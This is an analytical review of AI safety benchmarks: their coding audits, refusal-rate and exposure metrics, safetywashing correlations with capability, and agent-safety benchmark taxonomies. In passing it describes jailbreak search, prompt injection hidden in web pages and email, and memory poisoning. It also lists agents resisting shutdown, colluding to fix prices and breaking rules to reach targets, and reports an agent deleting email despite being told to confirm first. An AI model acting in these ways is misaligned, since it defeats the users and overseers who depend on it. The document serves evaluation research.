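Two reviewers first practised labelling ten benchmarks and compared their results. Then one reviewer coded each benchmark, another checked the labels, and they settled disagreements by discussion. This is a weaker safeguard than having two people code each benchmark independently, because a checker who has seen a label may be inclined to accept it. The description of the coding gives no figure for how well the reviewers agreed, although their own checklist includes reporting one among its requests to benchmark designers. Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the exact counts as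 signs of trends rather than precise measurements.

That warning matters most for the small counts. If ten labels were wrong, a class with 170 benchmarks would still be a large majority, but the true count for a class with five could be anywhere from zero to 15.

### Known and unknown risks

Yu and colleagues sort benchmarks with the "Rumsfeld matrix", named after the American defence secretary who spoke of "known unknowns" in 2002. The matrix classifies risks by whether people are watching for them and whether they have evidence of how those risks happen.

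| Class | Meaning | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented failures that testers already watch for | Toxic replies to a fixed set of prompts | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Risks that testers expect but can't yet describe in detail | New jailbreaks found by automated search | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Failures that other fields have documented but safety testers overlook | Errors by a self-driving system in unfamiliar conditions | 5 |
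| Unknown unknowns | Failures that nobody had predicted | Herd behaviour among several interacting models | 2 |

GPTFuzz, one of the 33 benchmarks for known unknowns, automatically changes existing jailbreak prompts to look for new ones that work. Its designers knew jailbreaks existed but not which new ones they would find. One of the two benchmarks for unknown unknowns comes from Perez and colleagues, who had a language model write test questions and found tendencies they had not set out to test.

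The reviewers conclude that 81% of benchmarks do not examine unforeseen failures. The figure is less damning than it sounds, because a failure is no longer unforeseen once someone has published it. After Perez and colleagues reported their findings, for example, a new benchmark for the same tendency would count as a test of a known risk. The search also required the word "benchmark", but much of the work of finding unforeseen failures takes place in red teaming and incident investigations. And developers do need tests for known failures, since a new version of a model can reintroduce them.

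The reviewers' complaint about missing disclosures is stronger, because only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) state which risks they leave out. A jailbreak benchmark that covers only single messages, for example, could include a one-paragraph warning that it doesn't test gradual manipulation over a long conversation.

### Pass rates, severity and error

Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of outputs that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. The other 22 rely on their makers' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

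An unexplained severity scale can mislead almost as much as a pass rate. Suppose one model gives ten harmful answers, all at level 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and another gives five at level 1 and five at level 5. Both average 3, but if level 1 is a rude remark and level 5 is a working recipe for a nerve agent, few people would call the models equally safe. The average treats each step on the scale as an equal increase in harm, and Yu and colleagues found that benchmarks often leave unclear whether the steps are equal.

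Even one category can mix very different requests. Ghosh and others, cited by Yu and colleagues, found that prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct groups, including practical planning and role-play in a story. A model that writes a murder scene could get the same score as one that helps plan a murder.

The audit also found that 186 benchmarks (89%) use a fixed dataset and 143 (68%) test exchanges of one prompt and one reply. Earlier surveys had found gaps by type of output and by layer. The audit adds a gap within tests of text, most of which don't cover conversations beyond the model's first reply.

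Nearly all the benchmarks (198, or 94%) include some mention of uncertainty, usually in a disclaimer. Far fewer designers seem to calculate it. In the wider sample coded by Bean and colleagues, only 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Suppose two models refuse 180 and 184 of the same 200 harmful requests, or 90% and 92%. If the results are treated as independent samples, the two-point difference has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points. Comparing the models request by request might narrow that margin, but readers who see only the two percentages in a table could infer an improvement that may not exist.

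### Construct validity in 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six major conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened them down to 522. In a check on 50 papers, the model had an F1 score of 84%, which combines the share of its selections that were correct with the share of suitable papers it found. The screening therefore probably missed some benchmarks. A team of 29 specialists read the remaining papers and kept 445.

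One specialist coded each paper, and others coded a random sample of 46 papers again. Their average agreement was 0.524 on a version of kappa that assumes coders who guess would choose every option equally often. On a yes-or-no question, where guessing would produce 50% agreement, this corresponds to about 76% agreement. Bean and colleagues deserve credit for publishing this figure, which Yu and colleagues don't provide, but with this much disagreement, small differences between the percentages are weak evidence.

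#### What counts as harmless

The specialists recorded the *phenomenon* that each benchmark is meant to measure, such as reasoning, and whether the paper defined it. 78.2% of papers did, but the specialists judged 47.8% of these definitions to be contested, meaning that the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one. They often found this among alignment benchmarks, such as those for "harmlessness".

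If a model explains how burglars open a common type of lock, one testing team may mark the answer as harmful while another accepts it because locksmiths publish the same information. The model's harmlessness score then depends on which team tests it. Each team could apply its own rules consistently, so high agreement among its members wouldn't reveal the problem.

The disagreement can also be between social groups. Yu and colleagues describe a study by Ali and others in which men rated the same replies as less toxic than women did. Conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the replies than liberal and White participants did. A benchmark that uses the majority's label reflects the majority's view of harm, even where a minority is more exposed to that harm.

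Bean and colleagues advise designers to state the definition they use and, where there is no consensus, to list what it excludes. For instance, a harmlessness benchmark could specify that it ignores swearing in fiction. People would still disagree about the definition, but readers would know which one the score is based on.

#### From the definition to the task

Even when a property is well defined, measuring it requires suitable tasks. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. All the questions came from data that happened to be available in 12.3% of the benchmarks, and some did in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles large ones.

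A test's required answer format can also distort its results. About a fifth of the benchmarks (21.1%) require answers in a particular structure, such as a computer-readable list. A model that gives a safe answer in the wrong format may fail, and its designers might then spend months treating a formatting problem as a safety problem. Testing the formatting skill separately would show whether formatting caused the failure.

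#### Checking a score against other evidence

Of the papers, 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark measures what it claims to. The bar was low, since the reviewers also counted designers who only suggested that their test captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others that measure a similar property.

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) describes two kinds of validity that such comparisons can test. A test has *convergent validity* if it correlates with other measures of the same property, and *discriminant validity* if it can tell apart properties that should be distinct. For example, two good honesty benchmarks should rank models in much the same order, and neither ranking should simply match the models' order by general ability. Other researchers have run experiments to test for this second problem.

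Most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues coded measure ordinary abilities, and only 8.1% concern alignment, so their counts can't show how often safety benchmarks in particular have these faults. But together the two audits show that designers of both safety and ability tests have published scores without explaining how far readers can trust them.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

Many safety benchmarks use refusals as a proxy for safety. This works best when no acceptable answer exists, as with a request for a complete bomb-making recipe, and badly when a helpful answer could protect someone.

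Anthropic made this objection in guidance on safety evaluations published on November 13, 2026. A model that refuses every question about suicide could do well on a refusal test without comforting anyone or telling them where to find someone to talk to. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic counts a bare refusal to someone in crisis as a failure. Anthropic also wants models to help with legitimate requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity while withholding operational details that could enable harm.

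Anthropic's remedy is to measure two errors, harmful compliance and unnecessary refusal. Some invented numbers show why one rate is not enough. Suppose that 1,000 of every 100,000 requests are harmful:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 30% | 10 | 29,700 |
| B | 95% | 3% | 50 | 2,970 |

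A refusal benchmark would rank model A first because it answers 40 fewer harmful requests. But model A also refuses 26,730 more harmless requests, some of which may come from people who need urgent medical advice. The choice between the models depends on how harmful the 40 extra answers are, which neither percentage measures.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to favour this measure, because it sells access to its models and customers dislike needless refusals. The argument is still sound, and Yu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about refusal rates in an academic review.

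### The exposure formula across four kinds of content

The exposure estimates from Yu and colleagues multiply a model's failure rate, the share of harmful requests it doesn't refuse, by the prevalence of those requests. Their refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark that draws its categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. The prevalence figures come from WildChat. The rows for self-harm and hate showed earlier how the correction works, but the other two rows for Claude 3 Haiku change the picture much more:

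| Content | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Product | Per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.022 × 0.0005 | 1.1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.049 × 0.0014 | 6.9 |
| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 0.152 × 0.0079 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 0.194 × 0.0593 | 1,150 |

The full table in the paper's appendix is the better one for checking the arithmetic, because a shorter table in the main text swaps the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content. The prevalence figures are not swapped, so those two rows don't multiply out. The swapped refusal rates would give about 0.0015 for violence and 0.009 for sexual content, instead of the correct 0.0012 and 0.0115.

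Estimated exposure to sexual content is about 1,000 times exposure to self-harm content. Most of that difference comes from what people ask for, since requests for sexual content are nearly 120 times as common, while the failure rate is about nine times as high.

#### Which model looks safer

Within one category, the formula multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, so it can't change their order. Yu and colleagues write that the correction preserves model rankings, but the order can change when the categories are added together. Claude 3 Opus refuses 84.4% of all AIR 2024 prompts, and the much smaller Llama 3 Instruct 8B refuses 70.9%. But the four exposure estimates add up to about 2,000 per 100,000 requests for Opus and 1,370 for Llama, which refuses more of the sexual content.

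The new order isn't necessarily better, because it gives answered requests for erotic stories the same weight as answered requests about attacks. The story requests are far more common, so they determine the result. The sum helps estimate how often users will see a certain kind of content, but a ranking by danger would also have to account for severity.

#### Mismatched inputs

AIR 2024 scores each reply 0 for harmful compliance, 0.5 for an ambiguous answer and 1 for a refusal. Its refusal rate counts only the replies that score 1, so it treats an ambiguous answer the same as harmful compliance. This may inflate the exposure estimates.

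The formula relies on requests being similar in both sources. This is a particular problem here because AIR 2024 consists mostly of prompts that a language model wrote and people reviewed, while WildChat records what users typed. A user's request for a love scene and a benchmark prompt written to match a prohibited use could both fall under "sexual content", but a model might treat them quite differently. Yu and colleagues acknowledge WildChat's sampling bias. They aim to show differences in scale, and rough inputs may be good enough for that.

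They also assessed AIR 2024 against their checklist of 37 good practices. It fully met seven, partly met 15 and missed 15. It did well on defining harms and on checking its automatic judge against people (κ = 0.86), but it gave no margin of error for its refusal rates. A simple tally of the checklist would count a missing random seed as heavily as a missing margin of error, even though they differ in severity.

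### Adding severity: the copyright example

To get from exposure to risk, Yu and colleagues multiply by the severity of each harm. They chose copyright as their example because courts put a price on it. The calculation concerns a chatbot service with 1,000 daily users, each of whom sends ten queries a day:

- The service receives about 3.65 million queries a year.
- About 1% of them, or 36,500, use a jailbreak.
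- GPT-4 Turbo fails on 0.6% of copyright-related jailbreaks in a benchmark called HarmBench, which gives 219 failures.
- About 0.2% of alleged infringements lead to a lawsuit, or 0.44 lawsuits a year.
- A typical award is $31,591, so the expected cost is roughly $14,000 a year.

Yu and colleagues rounded each factor to a power of ten and arrived at about $10,000. They found no estimate of how many jailbreaks involve copyright, so they assumed that all of them do. This probably makes the result too high, although the calculation also leaves out requests that infringe copyright without a jailbreak.

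A larger problem has the opposite effect and makes the estimated cost too low. The figure of $31,591 is the middle of past awards on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from $1,000 to $10,000 counts the same as one from $10,000 to $100,000. Calculating an expected cost requires the ordinary average, which a few very large awards can raise far above the typical award. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the spread that Yu and colleagues report implies an average of about $400,000. The expected cost would then be closer to $180,000 a year.

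They present the example as an illustration and encourage readers to substitute their own figures. The example still shows that a failure rate below 1% can carry a real cost. It also shows that little of the final answer comes from the benchmark, because the choice of average alone changes the result about thirteenfold.

### Adolescents and platform share

The revised review includes a small benchmark on how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. Some prompts disclose a problem directly, some hint at it, some present it as role-play, and some reveal it over several messages. A language model graded the replies in five areas of counselling skill, such as building trust. Its grades exactly matched an expert's on 77% of 30 sampled items. With so few items, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 59% to 88%.

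Yu and colleagues then estimated a "potential-harm burden" for each chatbot. In simplified form:

burden = teenage users × monthly conversations × platform share × share of conversations about the problem × average severity-weighted shortfall in the replies

Only the last factor depends on how well the model responded. These are the estimates for suicide attempts that resulted in injury:

| Model | Assumed platform share | Replies rated below "Good" | Estimated burden |
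|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 12.5% | 15,900 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 10% | 9.7% | 7,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 12.5% | 1,200 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 have the same rate of inadequate replies, but GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated burden is about 14 times higher because ChatGPT's assumed platform share is almost 20 times Claude's (59 ÷ 3 = 19.7). With equal shares, GPT-5.6 Sol's burden would be about 30% lower than Claude Sonnet 5's, so its replies must fall short by less on average. The burden reflects how far replies fall below the threshold, while the rate counts only how many do.

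The platform shares are rough estimates based on survey data about which chatbots teenagers use, and the calculation assumes that users of every chatbot seek advice equally often. The Gemini row is also inconsistent. Its count of 14,000 monthly interactions implies a platform share of about 18%, or about 23% if the count includes only inadequate replies, but the table gives 10%.

Yu and colleagues state that the burden isn't an estimate of how many teenagers come to harm. It could still help a health agency decide which company to approach first, because a modest improvement to a very popular chatbot would reach many people. A parent choosing a chatbot for one child can ignore platform share and compare the quality of the replies. GPT-5.6 Sol's replies are slightly better here, but the benchmark is too small to establish which chatbot is better.

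### What benchmarks do well

Neither audit recommends giving up benchmarks. A fixed set of questions with automatic marking is fast and cheap to run, and others can repeat the test. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which presents an early version of an industry-wide test, argues that well-designed benchmarks can drive innovation but acknowledges that they can also mislead and narrow the direction of research.

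The greatest advantage of benchmarks may be comparability. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes them as the only type of evaluation that people can easily compare in numbers over time and across companies. Readers can also usually inspect sample questions, whereas reports on other tests often omit details needed to interpret a result. In the model documents that Epoch AI examined, benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

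A flawed test can still detect change if its error stays the same, just as a bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high still shows whether someone has lost weight. With AI models, the error may change. A developer might train a new model on material that includes the test questions, or teach it to refuse anything that resembles them, and the model's score would rise without a matching gain in safety.

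Comparability also depends on running the test the same way each time. Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that results can change with apparently minor choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the answers are arranged. Yu and colleagues therefore ask designers to record the exact version of the model, the instructions, the random seeds and the version of any automatic judge. Two companies that publish scores on the same benchmark without these details may have run quite different tests.

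### Anthropic's guidance of November 2026

Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) already described many existing sets of evaluations as limited indicators of a model's capabilities or safety. Anthropic's 2026 guidance covers many of the faults found in the two audits. It puts three steps first: defining what the test should measure before running it, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty.

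Much of the advice concerns conversations longer than one exchange. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* gives the example of a user who claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they amount to a plan for a romance scam. Anthropic therefore has another AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model writes. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

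Under that rule, the failure rate depends on the length of the conversation. If each reply has an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, a model will fail about 10% of conversations with five replies and 33% of those with 20. Testers can compare two models fairly only if their conversations are equally long. This is harder with a simulated user, which may stop after three messages with one model and continue for 15 with another.

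Simulated users also make it harder to compare models, one of the main advantages of a benchmark, because each conversation can be different. Anthropic's advice to use new and varied questions, so that models can't recognise them from training, has a similar drawback. A developer could keep a fixed set of tests for comparison with older models and add new conversations to look for failures that the fixed set misses. If a model improves only on the fixed set, the developer should suspect that it has learned those tests.

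The automatic judges also need testing. According to Business Standard, Anthropic found that they may miss harmful information, or give higher scores to longer answers or to models from the same company. A judge might pass a reply because it contains a warning, even if dangerous instructions follow. In TASTE, a benchmark that Anthropic introduced in August 2026, a model's judgements about proposals for safety research matched those of experienced researchers 60% of the time. Judging proposals is a different task from marking harmful replies, but such low agreement is a reason not to leave expert judgement to a model.

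Anthropic also recommends separating observational tests, which record how a model behaves, from causal tests, which check whether a particular change altered that behaviour. A developer who adds a safety filter and sees fewer harmful answers can't tell whether the filter caused the drop if the model's training also changed. The developer would need to test the same model with and without the filter.

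Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for applicants to a $5 million research fund, suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple tests and 100 for complex conversations. With those sample sizes, a 90% pass rate would have a margin of error of about two percentage points for the simple tests and six for the conversations. Researchers could tell a good model from a bad one with 100 conversations, but they would often miss a small improvement between versions. They would also have almost no chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

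## Experiments on the tests themselves

The two audits examined what designers had published about their benchmarks. To find out what affects the scores, researchers have to run many models through several benchmarks, or run one model through the same benchmark under different conditions. Experiments of both kinds show that a safety score can depend heavily on things other than safety.

### Safety scores and general ability

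A larger model may score higher on a safety benchmark just because it is better at tests in general, yet its developer may announce that it is safer. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues use the title word to mean presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. A company may do this for good publicity or a researcher for a grant, but it needn't be deliberate, since people also tend to label any work from a safety team as safety research.

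Ren and colleagues measured how closely safety scores correlate with general ability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of ordinary skills, such as mathematics and commonsense reasoning, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 results that varies most between the models. This sum, which serves as a model's capability score, accounted for about 71% of the variation between the chat models. For example, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

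Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they have no overall relationship.

A small invented example has five models and two ability tests:

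| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −2.0 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 0.0 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 20 | −0.5 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 30 | 0.5 | 60 | 65 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 2.0 | 55 | 60 |

The analysis gives the ability tests equal weight because there are only two and they rise together. The models rank almost the same on truthfulness as on capability. Only D and E swap places, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For jailbreak resistance, Σd² = 24 and ρ = −0.2. A company that moved from model A to model E could advertise a 25-point gain in truthfulness, even though any general improvement might have produced it.

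#### Which benchmarks follow capability

Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the 12 ability benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. These are some of the results for chat models, with every score turned so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts | 0.89 |
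| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of replies in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to known tricks | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
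| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology part | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The ETHICS benchmark tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, while MACHIAVELLI measures how it acts when unethical moves are rewarded in a game. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may correlate more closely with capability than tests of propensity do, but they warn against assuming this for any new benchmark without measuring it.

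Two versions of the same test can also differ sharply in how they correlate with capability. The correlation is −0.37 for BBQ's ambiguous questions and 0.77 for its disambiguated ones, which state who did what and so mostly test reading comprehension. BBQ's designers included the disambiguated questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety measure for its Gemma models.

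WMDP's safety score has a strong negative correlation with capability almost by definition, because the benchmark asks questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security and scores a model as safer for knowing less. A model too weak to answer any question would look very safe. Ren and colleagues conclude that developers can't easily use WMDP for safetywashing, because general progress makes the score worse. But a correlation of −0.88 with capability is as strong as one of 0.88.

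#### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Across chat models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 0.96. Another, the root-mean-square calibration error, correlated with it at only 0.20.

The reason is that the Brier score adds together two quantities. For a model that always states the same confidence:

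Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60% confidence to its answers. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, where the first term is calibration error and the second depends only on accuracy. A second model is right 90% of the time but always assigns 99% confidence. It is overconfident, yet its Brier score is only about 0.008 + 0.09 = 0.098. Someone who used the Brier score to choose the better-calibrated model would pick the wrong one.

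The experiment led to a usable fix here because the calibration error leaves out the second term. Ren and colleagues prefer such fixes to rules about how people should use a benchmark, since later researchers often ignore those rules.

### When safety really does improve with capability

A benchmark's scores can correlate with capability and still measure safety. If newer cars have both stronger engines and better brakes, braking distance will correlate with engine power, but a braking test still measures the brakes. Similarly, a model that knows more facts may mislead its users less often, which benefits them whatever the cause.

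Ren and colleagues accept much of this. They write that if a benchmark captures a real safety property and follows capability, the property will probably improve as models do, and researchers might then do more good by working on problems that will persist. Their accompanying post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, also says that some safety properties improve with scale. The paper's method section goes further, treating a high correlation with capability as a sign that a benchmark probably measures capability instead of safety. The correlation alone can't establish that, but it is better evidence about how much credit a developer deserves for safety work when a score rises.

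The correlation could also arise if the companies with the most capable models spend the most on safety training. Safety scores would then rise with capability even if neither affected the other. Ren and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis on base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants. TruthfulQA scores still had a correlation of 0.70 with capability, so safety training can't fully explain the correlation on that test.

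Rank correlation also ignores the size of a change. If the least capable model scored 79% on a safety benchmark and the most capable 81%, with the rest in order between them, ρ would be 1. Yet general progress would have added only two points, and a targeted safety method might add ten. Ren and colleagues therefore say a benchmark lends itself to safetywashing when it has both a high correlation and a steep slope, meaning that scores rise a lot as capability rises.

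A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Random scores would have a low correlation too. The lower figures are also imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6, and several of the models belong to the same families, so they aren't fully independent.

The paper's main finding, that scores on around half of safety benchmarks correlate strongly with capability, depends on which tests count as safety benchmarks. Ren and colleagues included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because researchers use it to study how people could supervise systems that know more than they do. They included Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, as a test of alignment with human preferences. Safety researchers have since used both to measure capability.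 Without such tests the proportion would be lower, although TruthfulQA and ETHICS would still be among the safety benchmarks that correlate strongly with capability.

### Later checks on newer models

*PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether agents choose dangerous tools and compares the results with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). The correlation between rating and safety was only about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and also one of the strongest tendencies to choose dangerous tools. This fits the earlier finding that scores on some propensity tests don't simply follow capability. The paper concludes that making models more capable doesn't inherently make them safer, which is reasonable for this benchmark, but the same comparison using TruthfulQA would probably have led to a different conclusion.

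*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language combinations, higher scores on a general knowledge test went with fewer successful attacks (correlation −0.47). The researchers then subtracted each model's average and each language's average to test whether a model is safer in the languages it handles unusually well, and the correlation fell to −0.03. The original figure therefore came from overall differences between models and between languages, which could have many causes. For example, the models scored slightly higher on the knowledge test in Spanish than in German on average, but attacks succeeded more often in Spanish (48.3% against 43.9%). Subtracting the averages also removes much of the real variation, so the remaining noise could hide a weak relationship.

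In the closest follow-up, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks and measured capability with GPQA and MMLU. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model labels stored records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe.

The correlation with capability depended on how R-Judge was scored. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to unsafe and harmless records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. Specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly passes, had a correlation of only 0.16, though it had been 0.85 with the first nine models. A benchmark therefore doesn't have a single capability correlation, because the number also depends on the scoring rule and the models tested.

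R-Judge's official score has a separate fault. It uses F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would catch all of them, and 52.7% of its warnings would be correct:

F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored below 0.69 and would rank below a rule that requires no judgement on the leaderboard, although all five could tell the two kinds of record apart to some extent. Balanced accuracy would give that rule 0.5, the same as guessing.

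These studies best support the claim that some popular safety scores rise with general ability and that developers should report by how much. No later study repeats the original calculation on current models with the same benchmarks, so the exact 2024 figures may no longer hold.

### Forty safety benchmarks for agents

Miles Li and four colleagues, in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, sorted 40 benchmarks by the risks they cover and the methods they use. Each benchmark tests how agents behave, and a benchmark can have more than one main target:

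| Risk | Example | Benchmarks with this as a main target |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents together | Agents collude to fix prices | 9 |
| Memory and stored state | Someone plants false records in an agent's memory | 7 |
| Autonomy and control | An agent resists shutdown | 6 |
| Privacy | An agent emails private data to a stranger | 6 |
| Prompt injection | A web page contains hidden instructions | 5 |
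| Misuse of tools | An agent pays the wrong account | 5 |
| Direct misuse | A user asks an agent to run a fraud | 4 |
| Misaligned goals | An agent breaks rules to reach a sales target | 4 |
| Physical and wider surroundings | A household robot creates a fire hazard | 3 |
| Robustness and reliability | An agent acts on something it has made up | 0 |

None of the 40 benchmarks was built mainly to test robustness, but seven cover it partly.

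Six further categories, which Li and colleagues call axes, describe how a benchmark works:

| Axis | Most common choice among the 40 | Less common choices |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pressure to misbehave | The environment, such as a booby-trapped email (13) | Other agents (9), incentives (8), the agent's own tendencies (6), the user (4) |
| Realism of the setting | Sandboxed, meaning an isolated imitation (34) | Real tools in isolated containers (4), live systems (1), tools imitated by a language model (1) |
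| Powers given to the agent | A fixed set of tools (26) | Open-ended tools (7), independent planning with memory (6), text only (1) |
| Scoring | Fixed rules (28) | A language model as judge (7), a mixture (4), human-written rubrics (1) |
| What the score describes | A single action (16) | A pattern of behaviour (11), an outcome (10), a disposition (3) |
| Treatment of usefulness | Not measured (24) | Separate score (12), joint score (3), test for needless refusals (1) |

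The last axis matters because a benchmark that doesn't measure usefulness has the same weakness as a bare refusal rate, and it can also give a good score to an agent that can't use its tools. Li and colleagues borrow the phrase "security by incompetence" from WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents. In WASP's tests, the attacks often started to work, but the agents were not skilled enough to finish what the attacker wanted, so a more skilled successor could be less secure.

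Three language models checked the first author's coding for mistakes. For 99.1% of the decisions about risk, none of the models suggested a change. The models had seen the labels they were checking, so Li and colleagues rightly don't present this as independent confirmation.

#### Several agents together

Multi-agent risk has nine benchmarks, more than any other category. All nine use sandboxes and fixed tools, and six don't measure usefulness. None tests how one agent's error spreads through a system in real use.

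A model that passes a safety test on its own may be less safe in a group, so testing single agents is a poor substitute for testing groups. In AgentLeak, agents handle confidential information in fields such as health care and finance. An auditor who checked only the final output would miss 41.7% of the privacy violations, because agents also leak information in their messages to each other. SafeAgents compared ways of organising agents and found that, on a set of risky coding tasks, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% of the time against a group with a central coordinator.

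#### Memory

Six of the seven memory benchmarks focus on memory, and all six study attacks. In AgentPoison, attackers corrupted less than 0.1% of an agent's stored documents and succeeded more than 80% of the time. In MINJA, attackers planted false records by asking ordinary questions, without access to the memory itself.

An agent can also lose a safety instruction without any attacker. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so software often replaces the older text in a long task with a summary. If the summary omits an instruction to ask before deleting anything, the agent may delete things without asking. Li and colleagues found no benchmark for this failure, though they cite a user's report of an agent that deleted email after being told to confirm its actions first. Such a test looks easy to build. Researchers could give an agent a rule, add enough routine work to trigger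 the summary, and check whether the agent still follows the rule.

Li and colleagues also argue that less realistic settings make agents look safer. They compare two benchmarks. OpenAgentSafety uses real tools and found unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of tasks with a safety risk, while ToolEmu imitates tools and reports a failure rate of 23.9%. The benchmarks use different tasks, so the gap could have other causes. Running the same tasks in both settings would be a fairer test.

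### Do agent benchmarks agree?

Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks for a user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether agents follow an attacker's instructions hidden in material they read. ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break ethical or legal rules when under pressure to meet a target.

To compare the four rankings, they used Kendall's W. Give each model a rank on every benchmark, and add up its ranks. If the benchmarks agree, some models will have very low totals and others very high ones. If they don't, the totals will be similar. With m benchmarks and n models:

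W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. Suppose two benchmarks rank three models. If both give the order 1, 2, 3, the totals are 2, 4 and 6, so S = 8 and W = 96/96 = 1. If the second benchmark reverses the order, every total is 4 and W = 0.

Li and colleagues report W = 0.10 and p = 0.94, which means that random rankings would produce at least this much agreement 94% of the time. If four benchmarks ranked at random, W would average 0.25, so 0.10 is not evidence of even slight agreement.

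Some individual results are striking. These are the percentages of unsafe results for three of the models:

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

A buyer would choose Grok 4.20 based on AgentDojo alone, but Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 based on any of the other tests.

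#### How much the comparison can bear

These benchmarks can disagree without any of them being faulty, because refusing a criminal's request and ignoring instructions hidden in an email are separate abilities. But their disagreement is a reason not to use one benchmark as a general measure of an agent's safety.

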